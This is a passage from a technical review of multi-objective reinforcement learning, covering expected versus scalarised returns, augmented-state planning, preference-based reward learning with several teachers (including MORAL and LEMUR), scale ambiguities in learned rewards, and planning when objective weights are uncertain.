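An agent that maximises ESR usually has to remember the rewards it has already received. Vamplew and Foale give a minimal example in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*. The first step gives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, whatever the agent does. The agent then chooses between (4, 0) and (0, 4), and the run ends. Its utility is the minimum of its total rewards on the two objectives.

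An agent that remembers the opening reward can choose the opposite one, finish with (4, 4) and earn a utility of 4 every time. An agent that doesn't remember it will choose wrongly half the time and finish with (8, 0) or (0, 8), both of which have a utility of 0. Its utility averages 2, even if it chooses at random. But under SER, choosing at random would be enough. The opening reward and the random choice each average (2, 2), so the average return is (4, 4), and its minimum is 4.

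The usual remedy is to plan with an augmented state, which combines the current state with the discounted sum of the reward vectors received so far. Kim and colleagues show how a past reward changes the best decision. If the agent has already earned (2, 0) when it chooses among (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9), its totals will be (11, 1), (6, 4) or (3, 9). The products are 11, 24 and 27, so the best choice is now (1, 9) instead of (4, 4).

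The agent doesn't need this memory if nothing is random or if only the last step gives a reward, because it then reaches a given state with the same accumulated reward every time.

Adding the accumulated rewards to the state multiplies the number of states, as any added memory does. When rewards are continuous or discounted, the same totals may never recur, so the number of augmented states can grow without limit.

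### Approximating the best policy by rounding

Peng and colleagues make this manageable by rounding the accumulated rewards. Their planner, Reward-Aware Value Iteration, works backwards from the end of a run of T steps. With no steps left, the value of an augmented state is simply the utility of what the agent has accumulated, u(**R**). With t steps left, the value is

V(s, **R**, t) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′, **R** + γᵀ⁻ᵗ**r**(s, a), t − 1)

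where P is the probability of each next state s′, and the sum runs over all of them. This resembles the ordinary Bellman equation, except that the planner carries the rewards forward and applies the utility only at the end. After each addition, it rounds every total down to a multiple of a chosen number α. If no step pays more than 1 on any objective, this leaves about (T/α)ᵈ combinations of totals for d objectives.

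Peng and colleagues prove how fine the rounding must be. Suppose that the utility changes by less than ε whenever the totals change by less than δ. With α = δ/(Td), the planner's policy has an ESR within ε of the best possible, and its running time is proportional to

|S|²|A|(dT²/δ)ᵈ

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The time grows only moderately with the number of states, whereas planning for every possible history would take time exponential in the length of the run. But it grows exponentially with the number of objectives.

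Even with two objectives, the guarantee requires a lot of computation. With the utility ln(x₁ + 1) + ln(x₂ + 1), a smoothed version of the product, the paper's formula gives α = 0.0025 for a run of ten steps and an error of at most 0.1. Each objective then has 4,000 possible totals, which makes 16 million combinations for every state and number of remaining steps. The guarantee also excludes utilities with sudden jumps, such as a strict floor, because a tiny rounding error near a jump can change the utility a lot.

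The tests used two grid worlds and much coarser rounding, with α = 1. In one world, a taxi had 100 steps to serve between two and five queues of passengers. In the other, an agent had 20 steps to collect resources while avoiding enemies, and one of the utilities tested there ignored the first two units of damage and then subtracted the cube of any excess. The planner had the highest average score in 19 of 22 comparisons. With five queues and the fifth root of the product as the utility, it scored 2.31. The best alternative, a learning method that also takes past rewards into account, scored 1.18. A policy that maximised an equally weighted sum scored zero on every taxi utility except one that is close to a plain average.

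Two of the planner's three losses were on the minimum. With two queues, it scored 3.00, while a simple method that alternated between the best policies for each queue scored 4.07. An exact planner couldn't lose to any of these methods, so the coarse rounding probably lowered its scores. Both worlds were also deterministic, so the tests provide little evidence about the situation in Vamplew and Foale's example, where the agent has to respond to chance events. Peng and colleagues extend their guarantee to an agent that must first explore an unknown environment, but they didn't test that version.

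### Learning from recorded runs

A planner of this kind needs a model of its environment. Kim and colleagues learn instead from a fixed set of recorded runs, and their method, AETDICE, can apply one non-linear function to each run and another to the averages. It maximises

G(average over runs of F(**R**))

where F turns the return vector **R** of a run into one or more utilities, and G combines the averages of those utilities into a single score. If F leaves the returns unchanged, this is SER. If G simply adds its inputs, it is ESR.

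The method has four steps:

1. It attaches to each recorded state the rewards accumulated up to that point and the step number.
2. It replaces each reward with the resulting change in F, as Nägele and colleagues do with their non-additive criteria.
3. It estimates how much more or less often the best policy would visit each recorded combination of augmented state and action than the recorded agent did. A penalty keeps this policy close to the data, and utilities with low averages receive more weight.
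4. It trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions, giving more weight to those that the best policy would take more often.

The theory requires G to be concave. It also requires the data to include every action in every augmented state an agent could reach, which is much more than ordinary methods of this type need. For example, recordings may show a taxi at every junction but never at a particular junction after it has given three rides to one group and none to the other.

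In a simulated taxi problem with two passenger groups, AETDICE's policies behaved as the definitions predict. The ESR policy served both groups in each run, while the SER policy served only one group per run and balanced them across runs. Halfway through a run in which the first group had already had three rides, the ESR policy switched to the second group and the SER policy kept serving the first. Kim and colleagues also tested a family of objectives between ESR and SER, and the share of one-sided runs rose as the objective moved towards SER. In a maze with three objectives, the SER policy had higher average returns, but its returns varied much more from run to run.

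Combining both levels is useful when a user wants each run to specialise but the runs together to be balanced. Kim and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to move in two perpendicular directions, with an exponential utility that favours going far in one direction. The robot always went the same way when G was a plain sum, but when G was a sum of logarithms, it went one way in 67 per cent of runs and the other way in 33 per cent.

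They also trained a simulated walker to maximise distance relative to energy use. When the utility put too much emphasis on saving energy, the walker often collapsed. They prevented this by adding a second utility that falls steeply as the safety return approaches 80 per cent of its maximum.

AETDICE is less useful when the user needs only ESR. With the exponential utility on the four-legged robot, AETDICE's ESR version scored 1,067. A simpler method, also by Kim and colleagues, runs a standard offline algorithm on the augmented state and scored 1,251. Even a weighted sum with all its weight on one direction scored 1,221.

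### When several timescales matter at once

Some users care about more than one timescale. In radiotherapy, for example, doctors limit the dose of each session to protect nearby organs, but the total over all sessions must be enough to kill the tumour. Mertens and colleagues argue that existing methods neglect such problems, and give the example of an invented workplace where three employees handle toxic substances.

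Each day for 30 days, a scheduler assigns each worker to one of three tasks. A worker's dose is the toxicity of the task multiplied by one minus the worker's skill, plus random noise. Without the noise, the daily doses are:

| Worker | Skill | Task 1 (toxicity 70) | Task 2 (toxicity 25) | Task 3 (toxicity 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 17.5 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 28 | 10 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 56 | 20 | 8 |

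The utilities are S-shaped curves. Each worker's score is close to 1 when the dose is well below a limit, ½ at the limit and close to 0 well above it, and the scheduler adds the three scores. The limit is 25 for a day and 400 for a month. Mertens and colleagues use per-step utility for the daily dose, ESR for the dose in a particular month, and SER for the long-term average monthly dose.

These criteria conflict. Only worker 1 can do task 1 without exceeding the daily limit, but doing it every day gives worker 1 a monthly dose of 525, which exceeds the monthly limit. Even without noise, no schedule keeps everyone within both limits.

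Mertens and colleagues used a different algorithm for each criterion and ran each with three random seeds. For the combined criterion, they multiplied the daily, monthly and long-term utilities and used an evolution strategy, which tries random variations of a policy and moves towards those that score well.

| Criterion | Algorithm | Schedule it found |
|---|---|---|
| Per-step utility | deep Q-network | workers mostly keep the tasks that match their skills |
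| ESR | policy gradient with accumulated rewards | workers rotate, and all three receive about 400 a month |
| SER | modified proximal policy optimisation | workers 1 and 2 rotate and stay below 400, while worker 3 exceeds it |
| All three | evolution strategy | worker 3 does task 1 even more often than under SER |

Mertens and colleagues call the evolution strategy a heuristic and the experiments an illustrative proof of concept. That caution is justified because the differences between the schedules may come from the algorithms as well as the criteria.

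By their formulas, without noise, dividing each worker's dose by one minus that worker's skill gives the toxicity of that worker's tasks, and the total across workers is 30 × 105 = 3,150 a month. If all three workers were exactly at the limit of 400, the total would be only 3,100, so at least one of them must exceed it. The most equal schedule gives each worker about 406, and the monthly scores add up to 1.4. If nobody ever switches tasks, they add up to 1.9, because workers 2 and 3 are well below the limit. Without noise, a fixed schedule has the same score under ESR and SER, so the equal schedule seems to come from a failure to find the best policy under ESR rather than from the ESR criterion itself.

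The combined criterion has the same problem. Again without noise, never switching tasks would score about 10.9 on the product of the three utilities, while always giving worker 3 the most toxic task would score 7.9. The evolution strategy mostly gave worker 3 the most toxic task, so it appears to have missed a better schedule. A heuristic like this can show that a policy with a given score exists, but without a guarantee or an independent check it can't show which schedule is best under the combined criterion. AETDICE wouldn't guarantee the best schedule here either, because an S-shaped utility of average doses isn't concave.

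Mertens and colleagues interpret the treatment of worker 3 as a sign that the employer needs more staff or better protection, which they suggest she might miss if she considered only ESR. She does need more staff or better protection, but the monthly limit alone shows this. The schedules sacrifice worker 3 because the utility adds up the workers' scores and its curve is nearly flat at high doses, so once one worker is far above the limit, further exposure barely lowers the total. If the employer judged each schedule by its lowest score instead of the sum, sacrificing one worker would no longer be worthwhile.

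## How are objectives and their relative importance learned?

The employer in the last example could measure each worker's dose, so only the utility function could be disputed. Often, though, nobody can write down the reward. A passenger can tell which of two rides was more comfortable, but not how many points of comfort to give each second. Researchers therefore fit reward models to people's judgements, usually comparisons. The fitted rewards have no natural zero or unit, which rarely matters with one objective but can change which plan ranks highest when there are several.

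### From comparisons to rewards

Most of these methods use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. A person, whom the literature calls a teacher, sees two runs, or two short segments of runs, and picks the better one. If the reward model gives them total rewards of R₁ and R₂, the probability that the teacher picks the first is

P = exp(R₁) ÷ (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

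The probability depends only on the gap between the totals, because dividing top and bottom by exp(R₁) gives 1 ÷ (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁)). With no gap, the teacher is equally likely to pick either run. She picks the better run 73 per cent of the time when the gap is 1, 88 per cent when it is 2, and 95 per cent when it is 3.

Training adjusts the model to make the teacher's answers as probable as possible. The loss for each answer is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the model scores the first run 2 higher than the second, the loss is 0.13 if the teacher prefers the first run and 2.13 if she prefers the second. The teacher never scores individual steps, but if she keeps preferring runs that go around a courtyard to runs that cross it, training lowers the reward for crossing it.

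Mu and colleagues' vector reward model, whose questions come with stated weights **w**, extends this formula to several objectives:

P = exp(**w** · **R**₁) ÷ (exp(**w** · **R**₁) + exp(**w** · **R**₂))

where **w** · **R** is the weighted sum of a run's totals. Suppose a teacher compares two drives, and the first scores 3 points more than the second on speed and 2 points less on safety. With 70 per cent of the weight on safety, the gap is 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 2 = −0.5, and the teacher picks the first drive 38 per cent of the time. With equal weights, the gap is +0.5 and she picks it 62 per cent of the time.

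Each answer constrains only one weighted combination of the objectives. If every question used equal weights, a model that rated the first drive 1 point better on speed and no different on safety would make the same prediction. The designer has to vary the weights across questions to tell the objectives apart.

Bianconi objects in the 2025 master's thesis *Multi-Dimensional Reward Learning from Preference Feedback* that this requires the teacher to know exactly which objectives the model contains, and that in most practical cases the teacher doesn't. If several people answer the same question without knowing the objectives, each may judge by different ones.

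### Learning from demonstrations and from rankings

An agent can also infer rewards from an expert's behavior through inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward function that makes the expert's runs likely. Weng points out that the original approach assumes an optimal expert, although people are known not to act optimally. A later version, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, allows for mistakes. In this version, a run's probability is proportional to exp(R) times the probability of its transitions, where R is the run's total reward. If there are no chance events and only two possible runs, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

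Sometimes a designer knows only the order of the rewards. Suppose an inspector grades each step of a plan as bad, fair or good but can't say how much better good is than fair. Weng turns this into a multi-objective problem by counting the steps that are at least fair and the steps that are good. A ten-step plan with six fair steps and two good ones has counts of 8 and 2, so it is at least as good as a ten-step plan with counts of 7 and 2, whatever the grades are worth. Comparing it with a plan that has five good steps and five bad ones, whose counts are 5 and 5, requires knowing how much a good step is worth relative to a fair one.

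### Learning the weights alone

When the objectives already have reward functions, the agent needs to learn only a few weights. It can use Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of a range of possible weights after each comparison. For example, an operator might put 80 per cent of her weight on either speed or safety, and the agent considers both equally likely. It shows her two runs, the first 2 points better on speed and 2 points worse on safety. If she favours speed, the weighted gap is 1.2 and she picks the first run 77 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent if she favours safety. When she picks the second run, the probability that she favours safety rises from 50 to 77 per cent, then to 92 per cent if she gives the same answer again.

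*MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) combines learning weights from comparisons with inverse reinforcement learning. It first learns one reward function from each expert's demonstrations. To learn how to weight these functions, it repeatedly trains a policy on the average of the weights that remain possible, requests a comparison of two runs, and updates the weights. It reduces the number of comparisons by selecting pairs of runs for which either answer would rule out many of the remaining weights.

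They tested it in a simulated burning room, a 6 × 6 grid with six lost people and a fire extinguisher in one corner. The agent had 75 steps and a known reward of 0.1 for each step spent at the extinguisher. It learned a reward for rescuing people from 50 demonstrations by another program. A simulated teacher then compared pairs of runs, preferring the one that saved more people and using time at the extinguisher only to break ties. Across three random seeds, the agent saved everyone after 10 comparisons but spent too little time at the extinguisher, and after 25 it came close to the trade-off the teacher wanted. A weighted sum usually can't express a strict priority like the teacher's, but here it can rank single runs correctly, because the number of people saved is a whole number and the extinguisher reward is at most 7.5 per run.

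### What comparisons leave undetermined

If every comparison shows two segments of 50 steps, adding 1 to the learned reward of every step adds 50 to both totals. The gap between the totals and the predicted answers stay the same, so no number of such comparisons can determine the right constant to add to the reward.

The constant matters when plans differ in length. If the footpath takes 14 steps and the park loop takes 22, adding 1 per step raises the park loop's total by 8 points relative to the footpath's, and subtracting 1 lowers it by 8. With a large enough positive constant, the robot would choose to wander instead of delivering its parcel. The constant does not affect the choice of plan if every run has the same number of steps, or if the task never ends and the agent discounts future rewards, because every plan then gains the same amount. Comparing runs of different lengths would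 help to determine the constant.

The scale of the learned rewards is a separate problem, because it depends on how consistently the teacher answers. Suppose two teachers each compare runs that differ by the same true amount. One picks the better run 88 per cent of the time, so her reward model learns a gap of 2. The other picks it 73 per cent of the time, so his model learns a gap of 1. If a planner adds the two models, the more consistent teacher unintentionally gets double weight.

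Overstating the steadier teacher's preferences can reverse a planner's choice. Suppose the steadier of two teachers prefers the footpath by a true difference of 1, and the other prefers the main road by 1.5. If both teachers count equally, the planner should choose the main road. But the learned differences are 2 and 1.5, so it chooses the footpath.

If a teacher's choices are perfectly consistent, they don't determine the scale of the rewards. The predicted probability of a choice reaches 100 per cent only when the gap between the two rewards is infinite, so once a model ranks every pair correctly, doubling all its rewards lowers the loss further. The scale then depends on when training stops and on the limits of the network.

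The table shows which ways of combining objectives these ambiguities affect, assuming that all plans have the same length.

| Rule | Constant added to one objective | One objective multiplied by a positive number |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto dominance | no effect | no effect |
| Strict priority without slack | no effect | no effect |
| Weighted sum with fixed weights | no effect | changes the effective weights |
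| Chebyshev distance from the best value of each objective | no effect | can change the ranking |
| Product | can change the ranking | no effect |
| Minimum or generalised Gini | can change the ranking | can change the ranking |
| Fixed threshold or limit | can change which plans pass | can change which plans pass |

Shifting or rescaling the learned returns can change which of the plans from earlier sections ranks higher. The plan with returns (4, 4) has a higher product than the plan with returns (9, 1), by 16 to 9. After adding 10 to every return, the second plan has the higher product, by 209 to 196. The first plan also has the higher minimum, but if the second objective's reward model gives values ten times too large, the returns become (4, 40) and (9, 10), and the second plan has the higher minimum.

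A convex coverage set is safer than any fixed rule. If the first teacher's rewards double, the plan that was best at equal weights becomes best when that teacher gets a third of the weight. The set still contains that plan, but a user who asks for equal weights will get a different one.

### Can normalisation repair the scale?

MORAL divides each learned reward by the average return its own expert would earn. Peschl and colleagues do this because large rewards make the agent overconfident about the weights. In the example of the operator who favours speed or safety, one answer gave odds of about three to one. If all rewards were ten times as large, the same answer would give odds of about 160,000 to one, and a single mistake by the operator would be almost impossible to correct.

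Dividing learned returns by the expert's return is risky if comparisons haven't fixed the constant added to the reward at each step. Suppose the expert's 50-step run has a learned return of 10 and another run of the same length has 5. After division by 10, the gap is 0.5. If the learned reward were one point higher at every step, the returns would be 60 and 55, and the gap would be only 0.08. If the constant instead brought the expert's return close to zero, division would greatly enlarge the gap.

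A designer could instead subtract each objective's average over a common set of runs and divide by its spread. This removes the constant and the scale, but it treats the usual variation in every objective as equally important. On the campus, the 8 watt-hour difference between the routes that use the least and most energy would count about as much as the difference between 1 and 8 collisions. Adding routes to the set could also change how the original routes rank against each other.

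A weighted sum works better when its weights are learned from one person who judges whole trade-offs. If the safety model's rewards are twice as large as they should be, the weight that best fits that person's answers is half as large, so the weighted reward stays the same. Peschl and colleagues make a similar point about their method. But someone must have the authority to judge between the teachers, and the learned weights don't correct a wrong constant added to a model's rewards when plans differ in length.

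### One reward model per teacher

Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, keep the teachers apart instead. Their method, LEMUR, fits a separate reward model to each teacher's comparisons and trains a set of policies with different trade-offs between the teachers. It works as follows:

1. An exploring agent spends between 50,000 and 100,000 steps looking for unfamiliar states, which provides varied behaviour to compare.
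2. Each teacher compares pairs of 50-step segments from this exploration, and LEMUR fits that teacher's reward model to the answers.
3. LEMUR recalculates the rewards of all the experience it has stored.
4. Six policies, each with its own weights on the teachers, learn from the shared store and add new steps to it.

Steps 2 to 4 then repeat. LEMUR spreads out the weights on the teachers and adjusts these weights during training, but doesn't learn them. Each teacher can choose among the six policies afterwards.

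The third step, relabelling, is necessary because the policies learn from old experience as well as new. Suppose a stored time step has learned rewards of (0.8, −0.2). After more comparisons, the models might rate the same time step at (0.3, −0.5). The record of what the robot did and where it ended up is still correct, but a policy trained on the old rewards would pursue outdated estimates of the objectives.

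All the teachers in the main experiments were programs. Each had a profile, which was a fixed set of weights on reward components that the simulator calculated but hid from the agent.

| Simulated task | Reward components | Teacher A's profile | Teacher B's profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | progress to the pad, landing, main-engine fuel, side-engine fuel | 0.6, 0.05, 0.3, 0.05 | 0.6, 0.05, 0.05, 0.3 |
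| One-legged hopper | speed, jump height, energy | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 |
| Two-legged "cheetah" | speed, energy | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| Robot arm closing a drawer | progress, effort | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 |

The teachers conflict only mildly in the lander, cheetah and drawer tasks, although Adikari and colleagues describe them as genuinely conflicting. They say that one lander teacher wants precise landings while the other wants to save fuel, but the teachers' profiles show that both care most about reaching the pad and differ only in which engine's fuel they want to save. In a further test on the cheetah, Adikari and colleagues moved the profiles as far apart as (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). LEMUR still achieved more than 90 per cent of the return of an "oracle", the same agent trained on the true rewards.

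The main version of LEMUR also receives information that real teachers might not supply: each teacher's profile and, with every question, stated weights close to that profile. When the researchers replaced these reward models with ordinary ones that output a single number and don't use the profiles, the agent still learned a compromise on the cheetah task, but its returns were somewhat lower and varied more between seeds. Stated weights help but aren't essential, at least on this task.

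### How LEMUR compares with other methods

LEMUR's competitors differ in how they use the feedback and in whether they keep the trade-off open.

| Method | Reward models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Naive pooling | one model for everyone's comparisons | one policy |
| Utilitarian | one model per teacher, averaged | one policy |
| MORAL | one per teacher, from demonstrations, then fixed | one policy for the learned weights |
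| PbMORL | one vector model for everyone's comparisons | six policies |
| Fair preference-based learning | one vector model, combined by a generalised Gini | one policy |
| LEMUR | one model per teacher, updated during training | six policies |

PbMORL is Mu and colleagues' method. Adikari and colleagues reimplemented and adapted the earlier methods for these tests, so the results may not match what the original versions could achieve. They ran every method with five random seeds and measured the true returns, which none of the agents saw.

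LEMUR came closest to the oracle for both teachers on all four tasks. PbMORL and the fair method did worse, but still learned more than naive pooling and the utilitarian agent, which made almost no progress. MORAL improved early on the hopper and then declined. The researchers attribute this to overoptimisation of its fixed reward models, which rate some behaviour too highly as the policy moves away from the demonstrations.

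These curves favour methods with several policies. For each teacher, the researchers took the best recent return from any of the six policies, so the two teachers' scores could come from different policies. A set of two policies with returns (9, 1) and (1, 9) would score 9 for both teachers, although neither policy does well for both. A single policy with returns (6, 6) would score only 6 for each. Noise adds to the advantage, because the best of six equally good but noisy policies will usually look better than a single one. The comparison with PbMORL avoids this problem, since both methods have six policies.

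Hypervolume is a less one-sided measure. The table shows averages, standard deviations, and the rank correlation between learned and true rewards. A correlation of 1 means that the model ranks all steps correctly.

| Task | Hypervolume, LEMUR | Hypervolume, PbMORL | Correlation, LEMUR | Correlation, PbMORL | Correlation, fair method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lander (thousands) | 11.0 ± 0.3 | 10.9 ± 0.6 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
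| Hopper (millions) | 3.67 ± 0.28 | 2.27 ± 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Cheetah (millions) | 48.6 ± 1.3 | 49.0 ± 1.2 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Drawer (millions) | 2.40 ± 0.97 | 3.03 ± 2.25 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.09 |

LEMUR clearly beats PbMORL only on the hopper task. On the other three tasks, the difference in hypervolume is well within the variation between seeds, and PbMORL has the higher average on two of them. LEMUR's policies are more evenly spread along the Pareto front, but this difference is also clear only on the hopper.

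Other evidence from the cheetah task favours LEMUR. The researchers looked for the single run that served both teachers best, scoring runs with a generalised Gini that gives two thirds of the weight to the worse-off teacher. LEMUR's best run scored 4,886 and PbMORL's scored 3,313. This tests for a compromise more directly than the learning curves do, because one run has to satisfy both teachers.

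LEMUR usually learned the order of rewards at least as well as its competitors, as measured by rank correlation. But when the researchers ranked whole runs instead of single steps, the fair method did better on the hopper, with 0.93 against LEMUR's 0.86. Rank correlation ignores added constants and scale, so a high value doesn't mean that two teachers' models can safely be added together. The scripted teachers made no mistakes in the main tests, so their answers didn't help determine the scale.

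Because LEMUR trains policies for a range of weights, a difference in scale does less damage than it would with one fixed sum, but it can still crowd the policies together. Suppose six policies start with weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 on the first teacher, whose rewards are ten times too large. The four intermediate policies then place between 71 and 98 per cent of the effective weight on her, and none of the six offers an even compromise. LEMUR's adjustment of the weights might spread the policies out again, but it made no measurable difference on the cheetah task.

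### Does pooling feedback do harm?

Pooling people's answers can erase a disagreement between them. If two people compare the same fast run and calm run equally often, one may always pick the fast run and the other always the calm one. A single scalar model then fits their answers best by giving both runs the same score, as if speed didn't matter, which neither person believes. If the first person answers twice as many questions as the second, the best-fitting model scores the fast run higher by ln 2, or about 0.7, so the trade-off depends on how many answers each person gave. Adikari and colleagues also cite a finding that pooling acts like a Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how many others it beats, and they note that its ethical justification is limited.

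The LEMUR experiments are weaker evidence for this argument than they appear. On the cheetah, the utilitarian agent's averaged reward amounts to a profile of (0.5, 0.5), halfway between two similar teachers, and LEMUR trains its own policies on weighted sums of the same kind. Something in the utilitarian agent's set-up other than averaging must therefore have kept it from learning. It may have lacked varied experience, since removing the shared store of experience hurt LEMUR's performance more than removing relabelling or the initial exploration.

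Adikari and colleagues explain PbMORL's results by saying that its pooled model has to average over conflicting labels. This is also doubtful, because the scripted teachers share the same reward components, so a vector model that knows the weights behind each label could fit both teachers without contradiction. A passage in the paper's appendix gives PbMORL's model one output per teacher, which would mean two outputs for the hopper's three components. That might explain the large gap on the hopper, although the lander would have a similar mismatch and shows no gap. On the cheetah, which has as many teachers as components, the two methods' rewards are about equally accurate.

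The case for separate models is stronger when nobody knows how the human teachers weigh the objectives, or when the teachers are experts on different things. An operator may know whether a robot placed a part correctly, while an engineer can tell whether its grip will wear out the joint. With one model for each, a designer can see whose judgement led to a bad plan.

### How much feedback does it take?

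On the cheetah task, LEMUR used 3,900 comparisons per teacher by default. More comparisons improved performance, but 260 per teacher were enough for adequate policies. With 300 comparisons, segments of 50 steps gave better final results than single steps, while choosing the pairs on which the reward models were least certain helped only slightly.

LEMUR also performed reasonably when the researchers reversed up to 15 per cent of the labels at random, and PbMORL's returns fell more. Because this test made both teachers equally unreliable, it doesn't show what happens when one teacher is much more reliable than the other, which is when adding the reward models together distorts the trade-off.

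With three or four scripted teachers, the learned policies stayed close to the oracle. Each new teacher adds a reward model and a set of questions, so the total feedback grows in proportion to the number of teachers.

The only test with human feedback was small. Members of the research team acted as the two teachers for the cheetah. One was asked to prefer fast running, and the other calm, low-effort movement. Each answered 200 questions about pairs of short videos in less than half an hour. A policy trained only on the first teacher's answers took long, bounding strides, and one trained only on the second's moved in a low crouch and covered less ground. Adikari and colleagues report that LEMUR produced a balanced policy, but they judged this by looking at the movement. They present the trial as a demonstration of feasibility, since people who know the method may answer more consistently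 than others would.

### When a teacher can't compare two runs

The teachers in that trial could skip pairs they found incomparable. Most methods discard such pairs, although they may be the clearest sign that a teacher has several objectives. Bianconi tries to learn from them. His teacher, like the expert Drago and colleagues consult, can prefer one of two runs or call them equal or incomparable. His reward model then has to assign each run a vector so that the vectors explain the teacher's answers.

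He lists conditions that any sensible model of such a teacher should meet. If one run is far better than the other on every objective, she should almost certainly prefer it. If the runs are the same on every objective, she should call them equal. If each run is far better on a different objective, she should call them incomparable. She should never call them incomparable when they differ by the same amount on every objective.

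His main result is that any model that meets these conditions has a non-convex loss, so training may settle on a poor solution. If a loss is convex, the loss halfway between two solutions can't be higher than the average of their losses. Suppose a teacher calls two runs incomparable. The model can fit this label by scoring the first run much higher on speed and much lower on safety, or the other way round. Both solutions have a loss near zero. Halfway between them, the runs score the same on both objectives, so the probability of "incomparable" is zero and the loss is infinite. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model has a convex loss when the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

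Bianconi then builds three models. Models A and B meet his conditions exactly or nearly, and both have non-convex losses. Model A measures how unevenly the runs differ across objectives. Model B considers every pattern of gains and losses, so it is much slower when there are many objectives. Model C has a convex loss but has to drop the "equal" answer and some of the conditions. Its predictions depend only on the sum of the objectives, so fitting it to data can't identify the individual objectives. In effect, it learns a scalar reward and treats runs with similar scores as incomparable.

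The non-convex models worked better than the theory guarantees. In a synthetic test with 4,000 training comparisons, two objectives and three features, models A and B roughly recovered the true rewards up to scale. One of the six true values has the opposite sign from both models' estimates, which looks like a misprint in the thesis. In a 5 × 5 grid world with three objectives, ten training runs from different starting points reached nearly the same loss, so poor local solutions weren't a serious problem there.

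When trained on all 44,850 pairs from 300 random runs in that grid-world test, A and B predicted the teacher's answers well, with F1 scores (a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.93 and 0.90. B's score fell to 0.68 with 5,000 pairs and to 0.28 with 1,000. The labels came from a simulated teacher that followed the learner's own model, and the designer supplied the correct number of objectives. Bianconi didn't train any policies on the learned rewards, and he knows of no public dataset in which real people could call two options incomparable.

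## What changes when the objectives are uncertain, changing or no longer observable?

A few comparisons usually leave a range of plausible weights for the objectives, and the agent may have to act before it can ask for more comparisons. The user may also change her mind later. After deployment, the agent may lack the sensors that measured its rewards during training. Planning methods can adapt to all three problems, but the evidence for how well they do so again comes mostly from mathematical analysis and simulations.

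### Planning before the weights are settled

Suppose an operator judges plans by a weighted sum of two objectives, with weight w on the first and 1 − w on the second. The agent knows only that w lies between 0 and 1, and treats every value as equally likely. Plan A returns (10, 2) and plan B returns (4, 9), so A scores 2 + 8w and B scores 9 − 5w. Averaged over the possible weights, A scores 6 and B scores 6.5, so an agent that maximises its expected score picks B.

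With a weighted sum, such an agent can ignore its uncertainty when it plans. A plan's average score over all the weights equals its score at the average weight, so the agent can act as if w were ½. But the plan it chooses may score well below the best plan for the true weight. If w is really 1, B scores 4, while A would have scored 10. The gap between a plan's score and the best available score is called regret, and B's regret can be as high as 6.

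Now add plan C, which returns (7, 6).

| Plan | Average score | Worst score | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (10, 2) | 6 | 2 | 7 |
| B (4, 9) | 6.5 | 4 | 6 |
| C (7, 6) | 6.5 | 6 | 3 |

Plan C ties with plan B on average, so expected-value planning can't separate them. Minimax-regret planning chooses C because it has the smallest worst-case regret. This method requires only the set of possible weights, not their probabilities.

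Worst-case planning, also called maximin, chooses the plan with the highest worst score. Of the three plans, that is again C, but the agent can raise its worst score by choosing randomly between B and C. If it follows C five times out of six and B otherwise, it averages (6.5, 6.5), which scores 6.5 under any weights. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to planning against an adversary, covers the general case of uncertain rewards. The best worst-case policy need not depend on the past, because the average return is linear in the rewards, but it may have to randomise. It may also depend on the starting state, whereas in an ordinary Markov decision process one policy can be best from every state.

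The random mixture of B and C has a worst regret of 3.5, so the two cautious criteria disagree. The mixture scores half a point more than C when w is 0 and half a point less when w is 1. It is better than C under the worst-case criterion because C scores lowest at w = 0, but worse under minimax regret because the best available score is 10 at w = 1 and only 9 at w = 0.

Regret has another advantage when the objectives were learned. Comparisons of equally long runs can't determine whether a constant has been added to every run's return on an objective. Adding 5 to every plan's score on the second objective leaves all the regrets the same, but raises A's worst score from 2 to 7, tying it with C's. Worst-case planning would therefore depend on a constant that can't be learned from the data.

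### Asking the question that matters

If the agent could learn w before choosing between A and B, its expected score would rise from 6.5 to about 7.9. The two plans tie at w = 7/13, or about 0.54, so the agent only needs to know whether w is above or below that value to get the whole gain. It can learn this by asking the operator whether she prefers A or B, which doesn't require her to estimate w.

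The operator's answer also reduces the worst-case regret more than C did. If the agent follows her choice, its regret can't exceed about 0.23, which it reaches only when w is close to 7/13 and C would have been slightly better. After one answer, even perfect knowledge of the weight would add less than 0.01 to the expected score, so if each question takes 0.1 points' worth of her attention, the agent should ask only one. If she gave the wrong answer one time in ten, the gain from asking would fall from about 1.4 points to 1.1.

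A question can reduce uncertainty about the operator's preferences without helping to choose a plan. Suppose the operator has said that her weight is below one half, so B is the best of the three plans for every remaining weight. Asking whether the weight is above a quarter would halve the remaining range, but no answer could change the plan. *QUIVER* (2026), a method that chooses designs rather than multi-step plans, selects questions partly by how much uncertainty they remove. According to the paper's limitations section, this may miss some aspects of decision quality. QUIVER also decides when to ask about preferences. On the harder test problems, versions restricted in the kinds of question they could ask had higher regret than the full method, even with 347 to 400 preference questions.

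Drago and colleagues study the problem of unknown objectives, and they call learning the weights of known objectives its dual. In *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023) solve a version of this dual for planners that know the environment and its reward vectors. The user compares either two policies or two small weighted sets of representative runs, which are easier to show her. With either kind of comparison, their algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy, and the number of comparisons grows only slightly faster than linearly with the number of objectives.

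### Eliciting rewards by regret

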